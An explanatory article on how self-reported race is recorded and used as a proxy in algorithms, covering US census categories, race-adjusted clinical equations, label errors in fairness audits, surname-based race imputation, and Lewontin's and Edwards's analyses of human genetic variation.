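# Self-reported race as a proxy for identity and biology in algorithms

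## What is self-reported race, and how do algorithms use it?

Self-reported race is the racial or ethnic category, or categories, that a person chooses for themselves from a list on a form. Hospitals, employers, researchers and census offices collect it, and their records supply it to algorithms, which are formulas and computer models that turn facts about a person into an estimate or a decision. Some algorithms, mostly in medicine, have given two patients with identical test results different scores because the patients reported different races. The best-known examples are equations for kidney and lung function. Defenders of the practice treated self-reported race as a rough guide to something in the body that nobody had measured. Critics reply that it records a social position, and that its links to the body are too weak, or too dependent on living conditions, to use on an individual. Much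 of the dispute is about whether self-reported race measures racial identity, genetic ancestry (the populations a person's DNA came from), physiology, exposure to unequal conditions, or some mixture of these.

A little statistical vocabulary helps. A prediction model estimates an outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years, from inputs that statisticians call predictors: age, blood pressure, smoking. In the simplest models each predictor has a coefficient, the number by which the model raises or lowers its estimate for that input. An invented example:

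score = 2 × (age in decades) + 3 × (smoker) + 1 × (group A)

Here "smoker" is 1 for smokers and 0 for others, and "group A" is 1 for people who ticked box A and 0 for everyone else. Two 50-year-old smokers score 14 and 13 if only one of them ticked box A. A fitting procedure chooses the coefficients that bring the scores closest to past patients' outcomes, so the coefficient for group A includes any average difference between the groups that the other predictors don't account for, whatever its cause. Doctors call this kind of rule race adjustment or race correction.

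### The list on the form

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House agency, sets the race and ethnicity categories for federal data. The current list, published in the Federal Register (2024), has seven minimum categories: White, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African, which is new. People answer a single question, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and may select as many categories as apply.

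OMB defines most of the categories by origins in the "original peoples" of a region. The regions are large, so the Asian category includes people with roots in Japan, India and the Philippines. It defines Hispanic or Latino by "culture or origin" instead. Black or African American means origins in "any of the Black racial groups of Africa", a definition that already presupposes races. OMB calls the categories "socio-political constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically.

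OMB wants people to report their own race wherever possible, a preference that the Congressional Research Service traces to the 1997 version of the standard. When they cannot, someone who knows the person may answer, an agency may copy the answer from an existing record, or an observer may judge by looking. The observer's judgement is called observed race, and it can differ from the person's own answer. Some public commenters on the revision pointed out that observed race may be the better measure for a study of discrimination by strangers, because it records what the stranger sees. A database column headed "race" can hold a mixture of all these kinds of answer, which is a practical problem for anyone building a model.

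OMB permits several ways to classify someone who selects both White and Black. The person can count in both groups, in a separate "Black or African American and White" group, or in a general multiracial group. OMB warns that the multiracial group may include more than half of the people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, or as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Anyone fitting an equation that uses race has to make the same choice, and the coefficient applied to someone who selects two races depends on it.

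The 2024 revision also changed which category some people belong to. Federal forms used to ask about Hispanic origin in a separate question, and agencies automatically counted people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as White, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census that would reshape voting maps* (2026). A Lebanese American recorded as White in a hospital's older records can have a different category in its newer ones, and an equation fitted to the older records has no coefficient for that new category.

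It is unclear whether the new list will last. OMB (2025) confirmed that its provisions remain in effect but postponed the deadline for agencies to comply, which is now 28 September 2029. OMB (2026) gave agencies until 28 March 2027 to submit their compliance plans. The Trump administration is also reconsidering the revision itself. Michigan Public reports that in May 2026 the Census Bureau halted its plan to update its largest survey, the American Community Survey, in 2027.

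Then in September the bureau proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. Its proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), describes race as "immaterial" to a count that "should be colorblind". Every census since 1790 has recorded race in some form. According to Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, the bureau could still ask about race in other surveys and take it from government records, but it has not explained whether those records would replace people's own answers. If they did, the national figures on race would no longer come from what people said about themselves in that census. The public comment period closed on 2 November with 149,928 submissions, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026). The bureau must send Congress its list of topics by 1 April 2027.

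Other countries classify race differently. Brazil's census has five categories of "colour or race". In 2022, 45.3% of people chose brown (*parda*), 43.5% white, 10.2% black, 0.8% indigenous and 0.4% Asian (Belandi and Gomes, *Self-reported brown population is the majority in Brazil for the first time*, 2023). The US list has no equivalent of brown, the largest group. Brazil's national statistics office, IBGE, accepts that respondents use different criteria, including family origin, skin colour, physical features and community belonging, and it treats race as socially constructed.

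Small changes in how a census asks about race can substantially affect the results. In 2022, Brazilian census takers had to read a definition to anyone who answered "Asian" and ask them to confirm. The census counted 59.2% fewer Asian Brazilians than in 2010, and an analyst at the statistics office thinks the extra question contributed to the drop.

The Netherlands classifies its population without a racial category. Statistics Netherlands' *CBS introducing new population classification by origin* (2022) sets out a scheme based on where residents and their parents were born. A person born in the Netherlands to parents who were also born there does not count as a migrant or a child of migrants, even if all four grandparents were Surinamese. These statistics would not supply the input needed for an equation with a coefficient for "Black".

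### Three uses in algorithms

An algorithm can use race as an input, as the invented score above does. This happens openly in medicine. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, cite a count of at least 42 clinical calculators with race or ethnicity among their predictors. Part of the reason is that the data are readily available. US federal grants for biomedical research require scientists to track enrolment by the OMB categories. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) criticizes researchers for then using those categories in scientific analyses that do not need them. Another reason is that doctors are used to adjusting for age and sex, so a difference between racial groups in past patients can look like another difference to adjust for.

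US law restricts the use of race in algorithms much more tightly in credit and hiring than in medicine. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants by race, so a bank that put a race coefficient into its credit score would be breaking the law, and the formula would be evidence of the violation. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, and a 1991 amendment specifically prohibits them from adjusting employment test scores, or setting different pass marks, according to race. However, a 1978 federal workplace standard on cotton dust required a racial adjustment to lung tests, to keep employers from turning away Black applicants. No comparable federal statute specifically forbids race as an input to a clinical formula, and medicine's recent move away from using race has come largely from the profession. By May 2026, Adibi and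 Sadatsafavi write, medical societies had removed race from their algorithms for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies refused to remove it from their calculators for chest surgery risk and bone fracture risk, because they judged the loss of accuracy unfair to underserved patients.

Testers may need race labels to check how a model treats different groups, even if the model does not use race as an input. The case that did most to start this kind of testing was COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS did not use race as an input, but in 2016 ProPublica journalists sorted defendants in a Florida county by race and compared how often the score had been wrong about each group. Their race labels came from the sheriff's office, so it is unclear whether they were self-reported.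 A label used for testing has to identify the people whose treatment is in question, whether or not it reflects anything biological. If the concern is how officials see those people, observed race may work better than self-reported race.

Such labels are sometimes hard to get. Except for mortgages, US lenders mostly may not ask applicants their race, so auditors of lending have had to estimate it from surnames and neighbourhoods. Employers' data may also become scarcer. For 60 years, tens of thousands of private companies have had to report the demographic make-up of their workforce annually to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against workplace discrimination. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* that the commission's Republican majority voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement.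 The commission's chair argued that the reports risk encouraging companies to justify discrimination in the name of diversity.

Finally, a model can infer race even when race is not one of its inputs. Researchers have trained AI models to predict patients' recorded race with high accuracy from chest X-rays and heart ultrasounds, although human readers see no sign of race in the images. This makes it hard to know whether a system is blind to race. Deleting the race column from a table of five predictors removes the explicit input, but the other four may still carry some of the same information. When the input is an image of a million pixels, the developers may not know whether the model's estimate depends on something closely tied to race.

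### Race as a stand-in

A proxy is a measured variable that people use in place of one they have not measured. (OMB also uses the word for a person who answers on another's behalf.) For example, a lender that does not know an applicant's income might use their postcode instead. According to the National Academies, researchers have used race as a proxy for structural racism, living conditions, language and religion, immigration status, skin colour, known ancestry, genetic variants and biological signs of stress. A single answer to a race question can hardly measure all of these well. Anyone who claims that race is a useful proxy therefore has to name what it replaces, and readers can then ask three questions about the claim.

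1. Tracking: does the proxy follow the thing it replaces? A postcode follows income closely only where neighbours earn similar amounts.
2. Added information: does it improve the estimate once the model has its other inputs? A lender who has seen the tax return learns nothing more about last year's income from the postcode.
3. Stability: does the relation hold in new places and times? A postcode that meant low income in 1990 may mean the opposite after two decades of rising rents.

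A proxy can improve predictions without tracking what researchers think it tracks. For example, researchers might add race to a formula because they believe it stands for a genetic difference, but the predictions might improve because one group lives in more polluted districts. The formula will then become less accurate when the air gets cleaner or the people move.

Even a large, real difference between groups can be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose a drug harms anyone who carries a certain genetic variant, which is found in 10% of people in group A and 2% in group B. Because the variant is five times as common in A, a doctor might conclude that members of A should not get the drug. For every 100 people in A, that rule would protect 10 carriers and deny the drug to 90 people who could take it safely. For every 100 people in B, it would expose 2 carriers to harm. If A makes up an eighth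 of the population, 800 people would include 10 carriers in A and 14 in B, so the rule would miss most of the carriers it was meant to protect.

If no test for the variant exists, the rule might still be the best guess available, depending on how the drug's harm compares with its benefit. Let *g* be the benefit of the drug to a non-carrier, *h* the harm to a carrier, and *p* the share of carriers in the group. Giving the drug to a member of the group is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *ph* on average, which falls below zero once *h*/*g* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*. That threshold is 9 for A and 49 for B. So if the harm is less than 9 times the benefit, everyone should get the drug, and if it is more than 49 times, nobody should. Knowing the group changes the best decision only between those limits, and even there, withholding the drug is a mistake for nine out of ten people in A.

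Group membership therefore tracks the variant poorly: with A and B of equal size, it accounts for just under 3% of the variation in who carries it. Membership is more useful as added information, but only until a person has a genetic test for the variant. Its stability depends on who is in the group. The sickle cell trait, for example, is common where malaria has been common, because it protects against malaria, and it occurs in people of various racial categories in many countries, although Americans have long thought of sickle cell disease as a "Black" disease. Similarly, if the members of A in one city descend mostly from a region where the drug variant is frequent, and those in another city from a region where it is rare, the 10% rate from the first city will be wrong in the second, even though everyone ticked the same box.

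## How well does a ticked box capture a person's racial identity?

At its simplest, a ticked box could measure what race a person considers themselves to be. Most Americans who tick only White, Black or Asian give the same answer each time. Many other people don't, partly because "race" refers to several things that usually, but not always, match. The sociologist Wendy Roth distinguishes six of these in *The multiple dimensions of race* (2016). *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) adapts her scheme for computer scientists, leaving out ancestry because many geneticists and sociologists object to calling it race.

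| Dimension | What it is | How researchers usually record it |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | How a person thinks of their own race | An open question, answered in the person's own words |
| Self-classification | The box or boxes the person ticks | A question with a fixed list of answers |
| Observed race | The race other people take the person to be | An interviewer's judgement, at first sight or after a conversation |
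| Reflected race | The race the person believes others see | "What race do most people think you are?" |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture and other features | Ratings or measurements |
| Racial ancestry | Where the person's forebears came from | Family history or a DNA test |

Self-reported race is self-classification, in which people fit their identity to a list someone else wrote. The box they tick can differ from how they think of themselves and how others see them, without any of these answers being mistaken. For example, a woman with a Black Dominican father and a white mother from Ohio may think of herself as Dominican but tick Black, or sometimes Black and White, if a form has no Dominican option. Strangers may take her for Black, while colleagues who have heard her speak Spanish take her for Hispanic, and she may believe that most people see her as Hispanic.

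Observed race also varies with the observer. *Self-reported race/ethnicity in the age of genomic research* (Mersha and Abebe, 2015) describes studies in Cuba in which family doctors tended to put a person in a darker colour category than other health workers did. Classification also varied by place. Someone with the same measured pigmentation could be called mestizo in Villa Clara province but pass as white in Santiago de Cuba, where more of the population is dark-skinned.

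### How often people change their answer

The best evidence on whether people tick the same box over time comes from the US census. *America's Churning Races* (Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2014) matched people's records from the 2000 and 2010 censuses. It excluded cases where a neighbour had answered, the bureau had filled in a missing race, or age or sex did not match. Of the remaining 161.7 million people, 9.8 million, or 6.1%, had a different race or Hispanic origin recorded in 2010.

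Consistency varied widely between groups. Among people who were not Hispanic, 1.6% of those who reported only White in 2000 had left that category by 2010, compared with 3.7% for Black and 4.7% for Asian. For American Indian or Alaska Native, it was 31%. Almost as many people joined that category as left it, so its total in the matched data fell by only 0.3%, and the group would have looked stable to anyone comparing totals. Only 23% of people who reported both White and American Indian gave the same answer ten years later.

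Turnover like this can produce misleading trends. If a well-educated woman switches from one box to another, average education falls in the group she left and rises in the group she joined, although nobody's schooling has changed. Similarly, a developer who fits an equation to American Indian patients in 2000 and uses it for American Indian patients in 2010 is applying it to a substantially different set of people.

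The 6.1% figure is probably too low nationally, because the matched data contain 64% of the non-Hispanic white population of 2000 but much smaller shares of most of the groups whose answers change most. Other errors raise the figure. Liebler and colleagues expect that between 0.2% and 1.2% of their matches join the records of two different people. They also can't tell who filled in each household's form, so some apparent changes must come from a parent answering for a child in 2000 and the child, now grown up, answering in 2010.

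The same inconsistency shows up over much shorter periods, which suggests that these figures don't simply reflect millions of people rethinking who they are. When the Census Bureau re-interviewed households soon after the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010, 4%, 8% and 6% of people were reported as a different race from the one on the census form. In a survey of adolescents in 1994–95, 12% gave one race at home and another at school. *Ethnoracial Transformations?* (Anders, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2010 census answers of 22.9 million adults with their answers to the American Community Survey between 2010 and 2019. Overall, 6.9% had changed, some within a single year. A person with one Cherokee grandparent can truthfully tick one box in March and two in October. If an equation includes a race coefficient, this changes the person's score just as a real change of identity would,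 even though their body is the same.

Anders and colleagues also found that people with lower incomes changed their answers more often, and that people born in the 1980s did so more than twice as often as people born in the 1920s. Inconsistent labels are therefore more common in some groups than in others, which matters for anyone using racial labels to measure inequality.

### Wording and coding

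The design of a form affects people's answers. When federal forms still had a separate question on Hispanic origin, about half of Hispanic respondents identified as white. In a 2015 test of a single combined question, 70% chose only Hispanic, and the share identifying as white fell to 19%. Many Hispanic people don't recognize themselves in any of the race categories, and many Hispanic participants in the genetic research programme All of Us chose none of them. The examples printed beside a box may also matter. The 2000 census gave none for "other" Hispanic origins, and according to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), data users worried that this had led people to write generic answers such as "Spanish", causing undercounts of specific groups.

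How the U.S. Census Bureau processes an answer can matter more than how it words the question. In 2010 its system kept only the first 30 characters of each write-in answer. The bureau's *Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs* (2021) gives the example of a person who wrote "Mexican American Indian and Portuguese and African American". The system stored only "Mexican American Indian and Po", so the bureau never coded the person as African American. In 2020 it kept the whole answer.

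The multiracial share of the population recorded by the US census rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, and newspapers wrote of a multiracial boom. Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, argue that most of the increase was an artefact. For the first time, the form asked people who ticked White or Black to write in their "origins", and software added a race whenever an origin did not fit the box. Someone who ticked only White and wrote "Argentina" became White and "some other race". A white emigrant from South Africa who wrote in "South Africa" became White and Black. Federal agencies generally count a person who is White and one minority race with the minority for civil rights purposes, so this emigrant could be included in the Black total without having ticked Black.

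Starr and Pao have good evidence. The bureau's yearly survey had put the multiracial share at 3.4% in 2019, and a real tripling in one year is hard to believe. If more people were being born to mixed couples or adopting a mixed identity, the rise should have been steepest among the young, but the multiracial count grew by almost 700% among people over 65 and less in younger age groups. After the yearly survey adopted the new coding, the number of Hispanic people counted as only White dropped by about two thirds between 2019 and 2021, while the number counted as White and "some other race" grew roughly eightfold. Anders and colleagues tracked individuals and found that about 80% of the people counted as Hispanic and multiracial in 2020 had been counted as Hispanic and White in 2010.

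The bureau stands by its count, and told the Associated Press (in a story carried by Newsday) that millions more people "reported multiple responses to the race question" than in 2010. That may well be true, but the dispute is about whether writing down a country counts as reporting a race. There was also some real growth, which *Rise of Multiracials* (Ventura and Flores, 2025) finds particularly among Asian and Black Americans, alongside a spike among Hispanic people who chose "some other race". On balance, the 2020 figure measures something closer to known ancestry than to identity, so a researcher who compares it with the 2010 figure is comparing two different dimensions of race.

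Researchers also lose information when they translate detailed answers into standard categories. *Information Loss in Harmonizing Granular Race and Ethnicity Data* describes a Caribbean health study of 1,211 people, some of whom chose only "Caribbean" or only "Puerto Rican or Boricua". Under the US federal standard, 28% of the participants are classified as "more than one race", which groups someone who is Black and Asian with someone who ticked only "mixed".

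### Labels in medical and police records

An algorithm rarely gets its race data directly from the person. Hanna and colleagues report that Roth's review includes several studies in which people's own answers differ from their medical records or death certificates. Race may also be missing from a clinic's record when it is needed. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025), Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues examined the records of more than 5 million patients at over 1,000 US primary care practices, in a database that dates every update. Race was often recorded only after repeated visits, and these delays were more common in some groups than in others. They then recalculated what an auditor would have found using only the races on file at the time. For a single practice, it was not uncommon for estimates of how common a condition was in a racial group to be off by 10 percentage points or more.

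The origin of the race labels is even less clear in the best-known dataset in fairness research, which ProPublica used to test COMPAS. The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had sorted defendants into Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other, with 343 cases in Other. The office thus counted Hispanic as a race, although federal standards at the time treated it as an ethnicity. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. Police forces may ask the person, copy a state record or judge by eye, and a person's recorded race can differ from one record to another in the same jurisdiction. Hundreds of papers have cited the ProPublica analysis, and some have reused its data to test new definitions of fairness.

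Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, objected that researchers had examined the COMPAS score closely but had barely examined the sheriff's racial labels. Hanna and colleagues argue more broadly that fairness researchers typically treat race as a fixed attribute, recorded in a column with a handful of values, and define fairness as equality of some statistic between those values. These definitions work the same way if the group names are swapped, so they don't account for the fact that one group has historically dominated the other.

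The two papers propose different remedies. Benthall and Haynes worry that any use of racial categories entrenches them, so they propose using software to detect segregation directly, from where people live and whom they know, and to group people on that basis. Hanna and colleagues reply that such groups would make little sense for studying courts or schools, and that people would interpret them as races anyway. They would keep the categories and have researchers justify, each time, which dimension of race they are measuring. This advice is more practical, because a test without racial categories can't show whether officials treat people differently according to race.

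### What wrong labels do to a fairness test

A common fairness test compares false positive rates, which here means the share of people who did not reoffend whom the score marked as high risk. Suppose the true rate is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. Suppose also that, among people who did not reoffend, the groups are the same size and a random 10% of each carry the other's label. The people labelled A are then 90% A and 10% B, so their measured rate is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38%. The measured rate for those labelled B is 22%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. In general, if a share *m* of each group has the wrong label, the measured gap is (1 − 2*m*) times the true one.

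Mislabelling distorts results more when a group is small. Suppose A has 100 people, B has 900, and 10 per cent of each group is labelled as the other. The people labelled A are then 90 members of A and 90 members of B. Half of them are from the wrong group, and the measured gap drops to about 10 points.

Those errors were random, but errors related to the score can widen or narrow the measured gap. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, with 40 false positives in A and 20 in B. If ten false positives from B are labelled A, and ten people from A whom the score correctly marked as low risk are labelled B, the measured counts become 50 and 10, and the gap doubles. If instead the ten mislabelled people from A are false positives and the ten from B were correctly marked as low risk, both counts become 30 and the gap disappears.

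| Which 10% of each group have the wrong label | Measured rate in A | Measured rate in B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the true rates) | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| A random 10%, groups of equal size | 38% | 22% | 16 |
| A random 10%, B nine times as large as A | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Only false positives from B, only correctly scored people from A | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| Only correctly scored people from B, only false positives from A | 30% | 30% | 0 |

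Hanna and colleagues cite research by the sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner, who found that Americans who lose a job or go to prison may afterwards identify with a darker racial category, and those who rise socially with a lighter one. If a long arrest record raises both a defendant's risk score and the chance of being recorded as Black, more false positives will be counted in the Black group, and the score will look more unequal than it is. Nobody knows whether this happened in Broward County, because the source of the race labels there has not been established.

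Random errors in recorded race would have made COMPAS's racial gap look smaller than it was. To defend COMPAS by pointing to such errors, someone would have to show that they were skewed in a way that exaggerated the gap.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

Auditors of lending who have to estimate race often use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname and on where each racial group lives:

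P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

In a hypothetical city with only Black and white residents, 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. A certain neighbourhood contains 1% of the city's Black residents and 4% of its white residents. Multiplying the percentages for each group gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for white, so someone with that surname who lives there has a 0.6/2.2, or 27%, probability of being Black. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. An auditor can then count this person as 0.27 of a Black borrower and 0.73 of a white one, which tends to give less biased group totals than counting them as entirely white, provided the probabilities are accurate on average. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method in 2013 to detect racial disparities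 in car loans, and critics of the bureau attacked the method as statistically invalid.

*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) calls a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and holds that every gender prediction does so to some degree. Dong and Wang treat validity, or whether the resulting measurement is any good, as a separate question. An employer who discriminates based on the names on CVs is reacting to perceived gender, which an outsider can estimate. A guess can therefore help to reveal that women as a group get fewer interviews, even if it has no authority over any individual. Dong and Wang would allow guesses only for such group measurements, only when there is no reasonable alternative, and only if the researcher specifies narrowly what the guess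 refers to. They say that many of their arguments may apply to race but don't work this out.

The argument about validity also applies to race. A loan officer who sees only a file reacts to the applicant's name and address, so an estimate built from them seems well suited to the problem. But the census data behind the estimate are self-reports, so the method estimates which box the applicant would tick, and the officer may infer a different race from the same surname. Measuring perceived race would require asking loan officers what race they infer from such files, as Dong and Wang recommend asking recruiters about gender.

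Group totals can be wrong too. Gosciak and colleagues used a version of the method that also considers first names to fill in race data that arrived late in their medical records. It guessed individual patients' race fairly accurately but did not significantly reduce the errors in the disparity estimates across the outcomes they studied. One possible reason is the same problem that made the gap double or vanish above. The method tends to miss Black patients who live in mostly white neighbourhoods and have names common among white people, and if their health differs from that of other Black patients, the mistakes don't cancel out.

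The argument about legitimacy applies less well to race. It relies on the idea that people have the final say on their own gender. Fewer people would grant anyone the same authority over their race, since most think that ancestry limits which race someone can truthfully claim, and Native American tribes decide their own membership. But the case against guessing the race of individuals doesn't depend on that idea. Facebook once let US advertisers choose audiences by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages people engaged with and not from anything they had said about their race. ProPublica showed that advertisers could use this to keep Black, Hispanic and Asian users from seeing housing adverts. The exclusion was wrong, and would have been just as wrong if every guess had been correct. So Dong and Wang's rule, to measure groups and leave individuals alone, is also sound for race,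 though largely for a different reason.

### Which measure for which purpose

Hanna and colleagues, following Roth, match each dimension of race to the outcomes it can help explain. They suggest using race as observed at first sight to study racial profiling by police, because an officer in a passing car has nothing else to go on. For discrimination by landlords or employers, they suggest race as observed after some interaction, which can reveal accent, language and surname. Studies of voting or friendship should use racial identity as people describe it themselves. The ticked box suits population statistics and disease rates. For tests of face recognition, skin colour may be better than any racial category. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used it in their audit of commercial systems because they considered race labels too unstable.

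Howell and Emerson compared five ways of measuring race and found that self-identified race, recorded in five categories, explained the most variation in income, housing and health, even though discrimination by others presumably causes some of those differences. Where they can, researchers should collect more than one measure and check whether their results depend on which one they use.

When a kidney specialist enters a patient's race into a clinical equation, the box is a proxy for something other than the patient's identity or how strangers see the patient. The right dimension of race to use depends on what the box replaces. If it replaces a measure of the cumulative health effects of being treated as Black, observed race might be the better input. If it replaces a test for a genetic variant, ancestry matters, and the box is useful only to the extent that genetic differences align with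 racial categories.

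## How much human genetic variation lies between groups?

Any two people have the same DNA at more than 99% of positions, so genetic differences between groups can only lie in the small remainder. Where people's DNA varies, geneticists call the alternative versions alleles, and an allele's frequency is its share of all the copies in a group. Human groups mostly have the same alleles, but at different frequencies. For example, the allele for blood type O makes up about 63% of copies in populations that geneticists used to class as Caucasian, 71% in those they classed as Black African and 58% in those they classed as Mongoloid. O is the best guess for a copy from any of the three groups, so knowing the racial label would not change the guess.

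### Lewontin's calculation

Those frequencies come from *The Apportionment of Human Diversity* (Lewontin, 1972), the most influential attempt to measure how much of human variation racial categories account for. Richard Lewontin, a geneticist then at the University of Chicago, used published data on 17 genetic systems, nine of them blood groups and the rest blood proteins. He sorted the populations into seven "races": Caucasians, Black Africans, Mongoloids, Amerinds, Oceanians, South Asian Aborigines and Australian Aborigines. *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* (Novembre, 2022) recounts his later statement that he did the calculations on a bus, using a table of logarithms.

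Lewontin took his measure of variation from Claude Shannon's information theory:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the frequency of an allele, and the sum runs over all the alleles at the site. H is 0 if everyone has the same allele. With two alleles, H reaches its maximum of 1 when they are equally common and falls to 0.47 when one has a frequency of 90%. Pooling two populations with different frequencies gives a higher H than the average of the two, and Lewontin treated that increase as the variation between them.

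He calculated H for each population, for each race with its populations pooled, and for the whole species. In the Duffy blood group, one allele had a frequency of 7% among Black Africans, 41% among Caucasians and 100% among Oceanians. H was 0.938 for the species, 0.695 for the average race and 0.597 for the average population. Variation within populations was therefore 0.597/0.938, or 64% of the total. Differences between populations of the same race raised H from 0.597 to 0.695, which was another 10% of the total. The remaining 26% lay between races.

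Duffy was the most divided of the 17 systems. On average, 85.4% of the variation lay within populations, 8.3% between populations of the same race and 6.3% between races. Novembre interprets the last figure as the average percentage by which knowing a person's race would shorten a message reporting one of their alleles.

The 6.3% looks like a small averaging error. Lewontin had too few populations to calculate a racial share for three of the 17 systems, and he seems to have added up the shares for the other 14 but still divided by 17. Dividing by 14 gives 7.6%, which would not have changed his argument.

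His choice of populations and racial boundaries mattered more. He gave each population equal weight, so the Yanomama of the Orinoco counted as much as a large nation, and he expected this to exaggerate the differences between groups. He also wrote that the racial boundaries were arbitrary, because nobody could say objectively where to divide the continuum that runs from Papuans to South American Indians through Polynesia, Micronesia and Melanesia, even though nobody would mistake one for the other. He classed Hindi speakers as Caucasians and Turks as Mongoloids. Making Hindi and Urdu speakers a separate race would have raised the share of variation attributed to race, which would have been highest if every population were its own race.

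Lewontin concluded that racial classification was "of virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance". Since he also thought it socially destructive, he saw no justification for continuing it.

The figure for variation within populations has held up well, although it came from only 17 systems. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, cite a 1997 estimate of 84.4%, from 100 DNA sites, and a 2008 estimate of 88.9%, from more than 640,000 sites in 938 people. In the 2008 study, 9.0% of the variation lay between seven geographical regions. Novembre gives a range of roughly 80–95% across later studies. The share of variation between races is less stable because it depends on which populations researchers group together.

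### Working out FST

Most geneticists now divide up variation with the fixation index, FST, which is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups. They usually calculate it from expected heterozygosity, the probability that two randomly chosen copies of a site are different alleles. If a site has two alleles with frequencies *p* and *q*, that probability is 2*pq*. Then:

FST = (overall heterozygosity − average heterozygosity within groups) / overall heterozygosity

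Suppose an allele has a frequency of 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and the groups are the same size. Heterozygosity is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 in each group. The allele's frequency in the two groups combined is 0.5, so overall heterozygosity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. FST is the difference between the overall and within-group values divided by the overall value, or 0.02/0.50 = 0.04, so 4% of the variation at this site lies between the groups and 96% within them.

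These invented frequencies are fairly realistic. Edge and Rosenberg (2015), in *Implications of the apportionment of human genetic diversity*, suggest that a typical human site resembles a model in which the two groups' frequencies are as close as 0.4 and 0.6 or as far apart as 0.3 and 0.7. FST then ranges from 0.04 to 0.16.

A low FST does not always mean that groups are similar. If group A has five equally common alleles at a site and group B has five completely different ones, heterozygosity is 0.8 within each group and 0.9 overall. FST is only 0.11, although a single allele is enough to tell which group a person belongs to. *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity* (Edge, Ramachandran and Rosenberg, 2022) gives a real example, the HLA genes that doctors match for bone-marrow transplants. These genes have so many alleles that FST stays low, yet patients are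 most likely to find a close match among people of similar ancestry. Sites with only two alleles don't have this particular problem, because FST reaches 1 if the groups have no allele in common. The 2008 estimate used such sites, so it is a better guide to how much groups differ than estimates from sites with many alleles.

### Edwards's objection

By 2001 the 85% figure had become a slogan. A compact disc included with the human genome issue of *Nature* stated that two random people from one group are almost as different as any two people in the world. The Cambridge statistician A. W. F. Edwards, who had helped invent methods for reconstructing population history from genes, thought such statements made his field sound impossible. Edwards (2003), in *Human genetic diversity*, accepted Lewontin's arithmetic but called the conclusion a fallacy, because Lewontin had examined each site separately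 and ignored the information in combinations of sites.

Edwards used frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7, but his point also holds for 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose a "+" allele has a frequency of 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and a geneticist reads one copy per person. The best rule assigns everyone whose copy is + to A and everyone else to B. It misassigns 40% of people, not much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

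Now suppose the geneticist reads 100 such sites, which vary independently within each group, and counts the + alleles. Members of A have 60 on average and members of B have 40. The standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically are from their group's average, is √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. A dividing line at 50 is about two standard deviations from either average, so only about 2% of people fall on the wrong side, even though FST at each site is still 0.04.

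The extra information comes from a weak correlation between sites. In the two groups combined, a person with a + at one site is slightly more likely to have a + at another, because + is more common in A at both sites. The covariance between any two sites is only 0.04, but 100 sites make 4,950 pairs. Edwards also showed that a geneticist can find the groups without knowing in advance which people belong together or which allele is more common in which group. With his frequencies, two people from the same group match at 58 of 100 sites on average, and two people from different groups match at 42, which is enough to sort nearly everyone into two clusters.

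Others had made the argument before him. According to Novembre, Richard Spielman and Peter Smouse combined many sites in 1976 to assign Yanomama people to their villages, or clusters of villages, better than chance would. Shen and Feldman quote the geneticist James Neel, who pointed out in 1981, after several such exchanges, that the two sides were asking different questions. Lewontin had asked what proportion of variation, averaged over sites, lies between groups, while his critics asked whether the differences in frequency are large enough to sort people into a useful classification. In the worked example, only 4% of the variation lies between groups, yet people can be sorted if enough sites are used. Novembre likewise concludes that the two results don't contradict each other.

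Researchers still disagree about whether Lewontin's conclusion went too far. If "no taxonomic significance" meant that nobody can sort people by their genes, Edwards refuted it. Shen and Feldman reply that Lewontin was attacking the traditional system of races, which was based on the assumption that differences across the rest of the genome were as large as those in skin colour and hair. Much of Lewontin's paper supports their reading, though its last paragraph can easily be read as the claim Edwards refuted.

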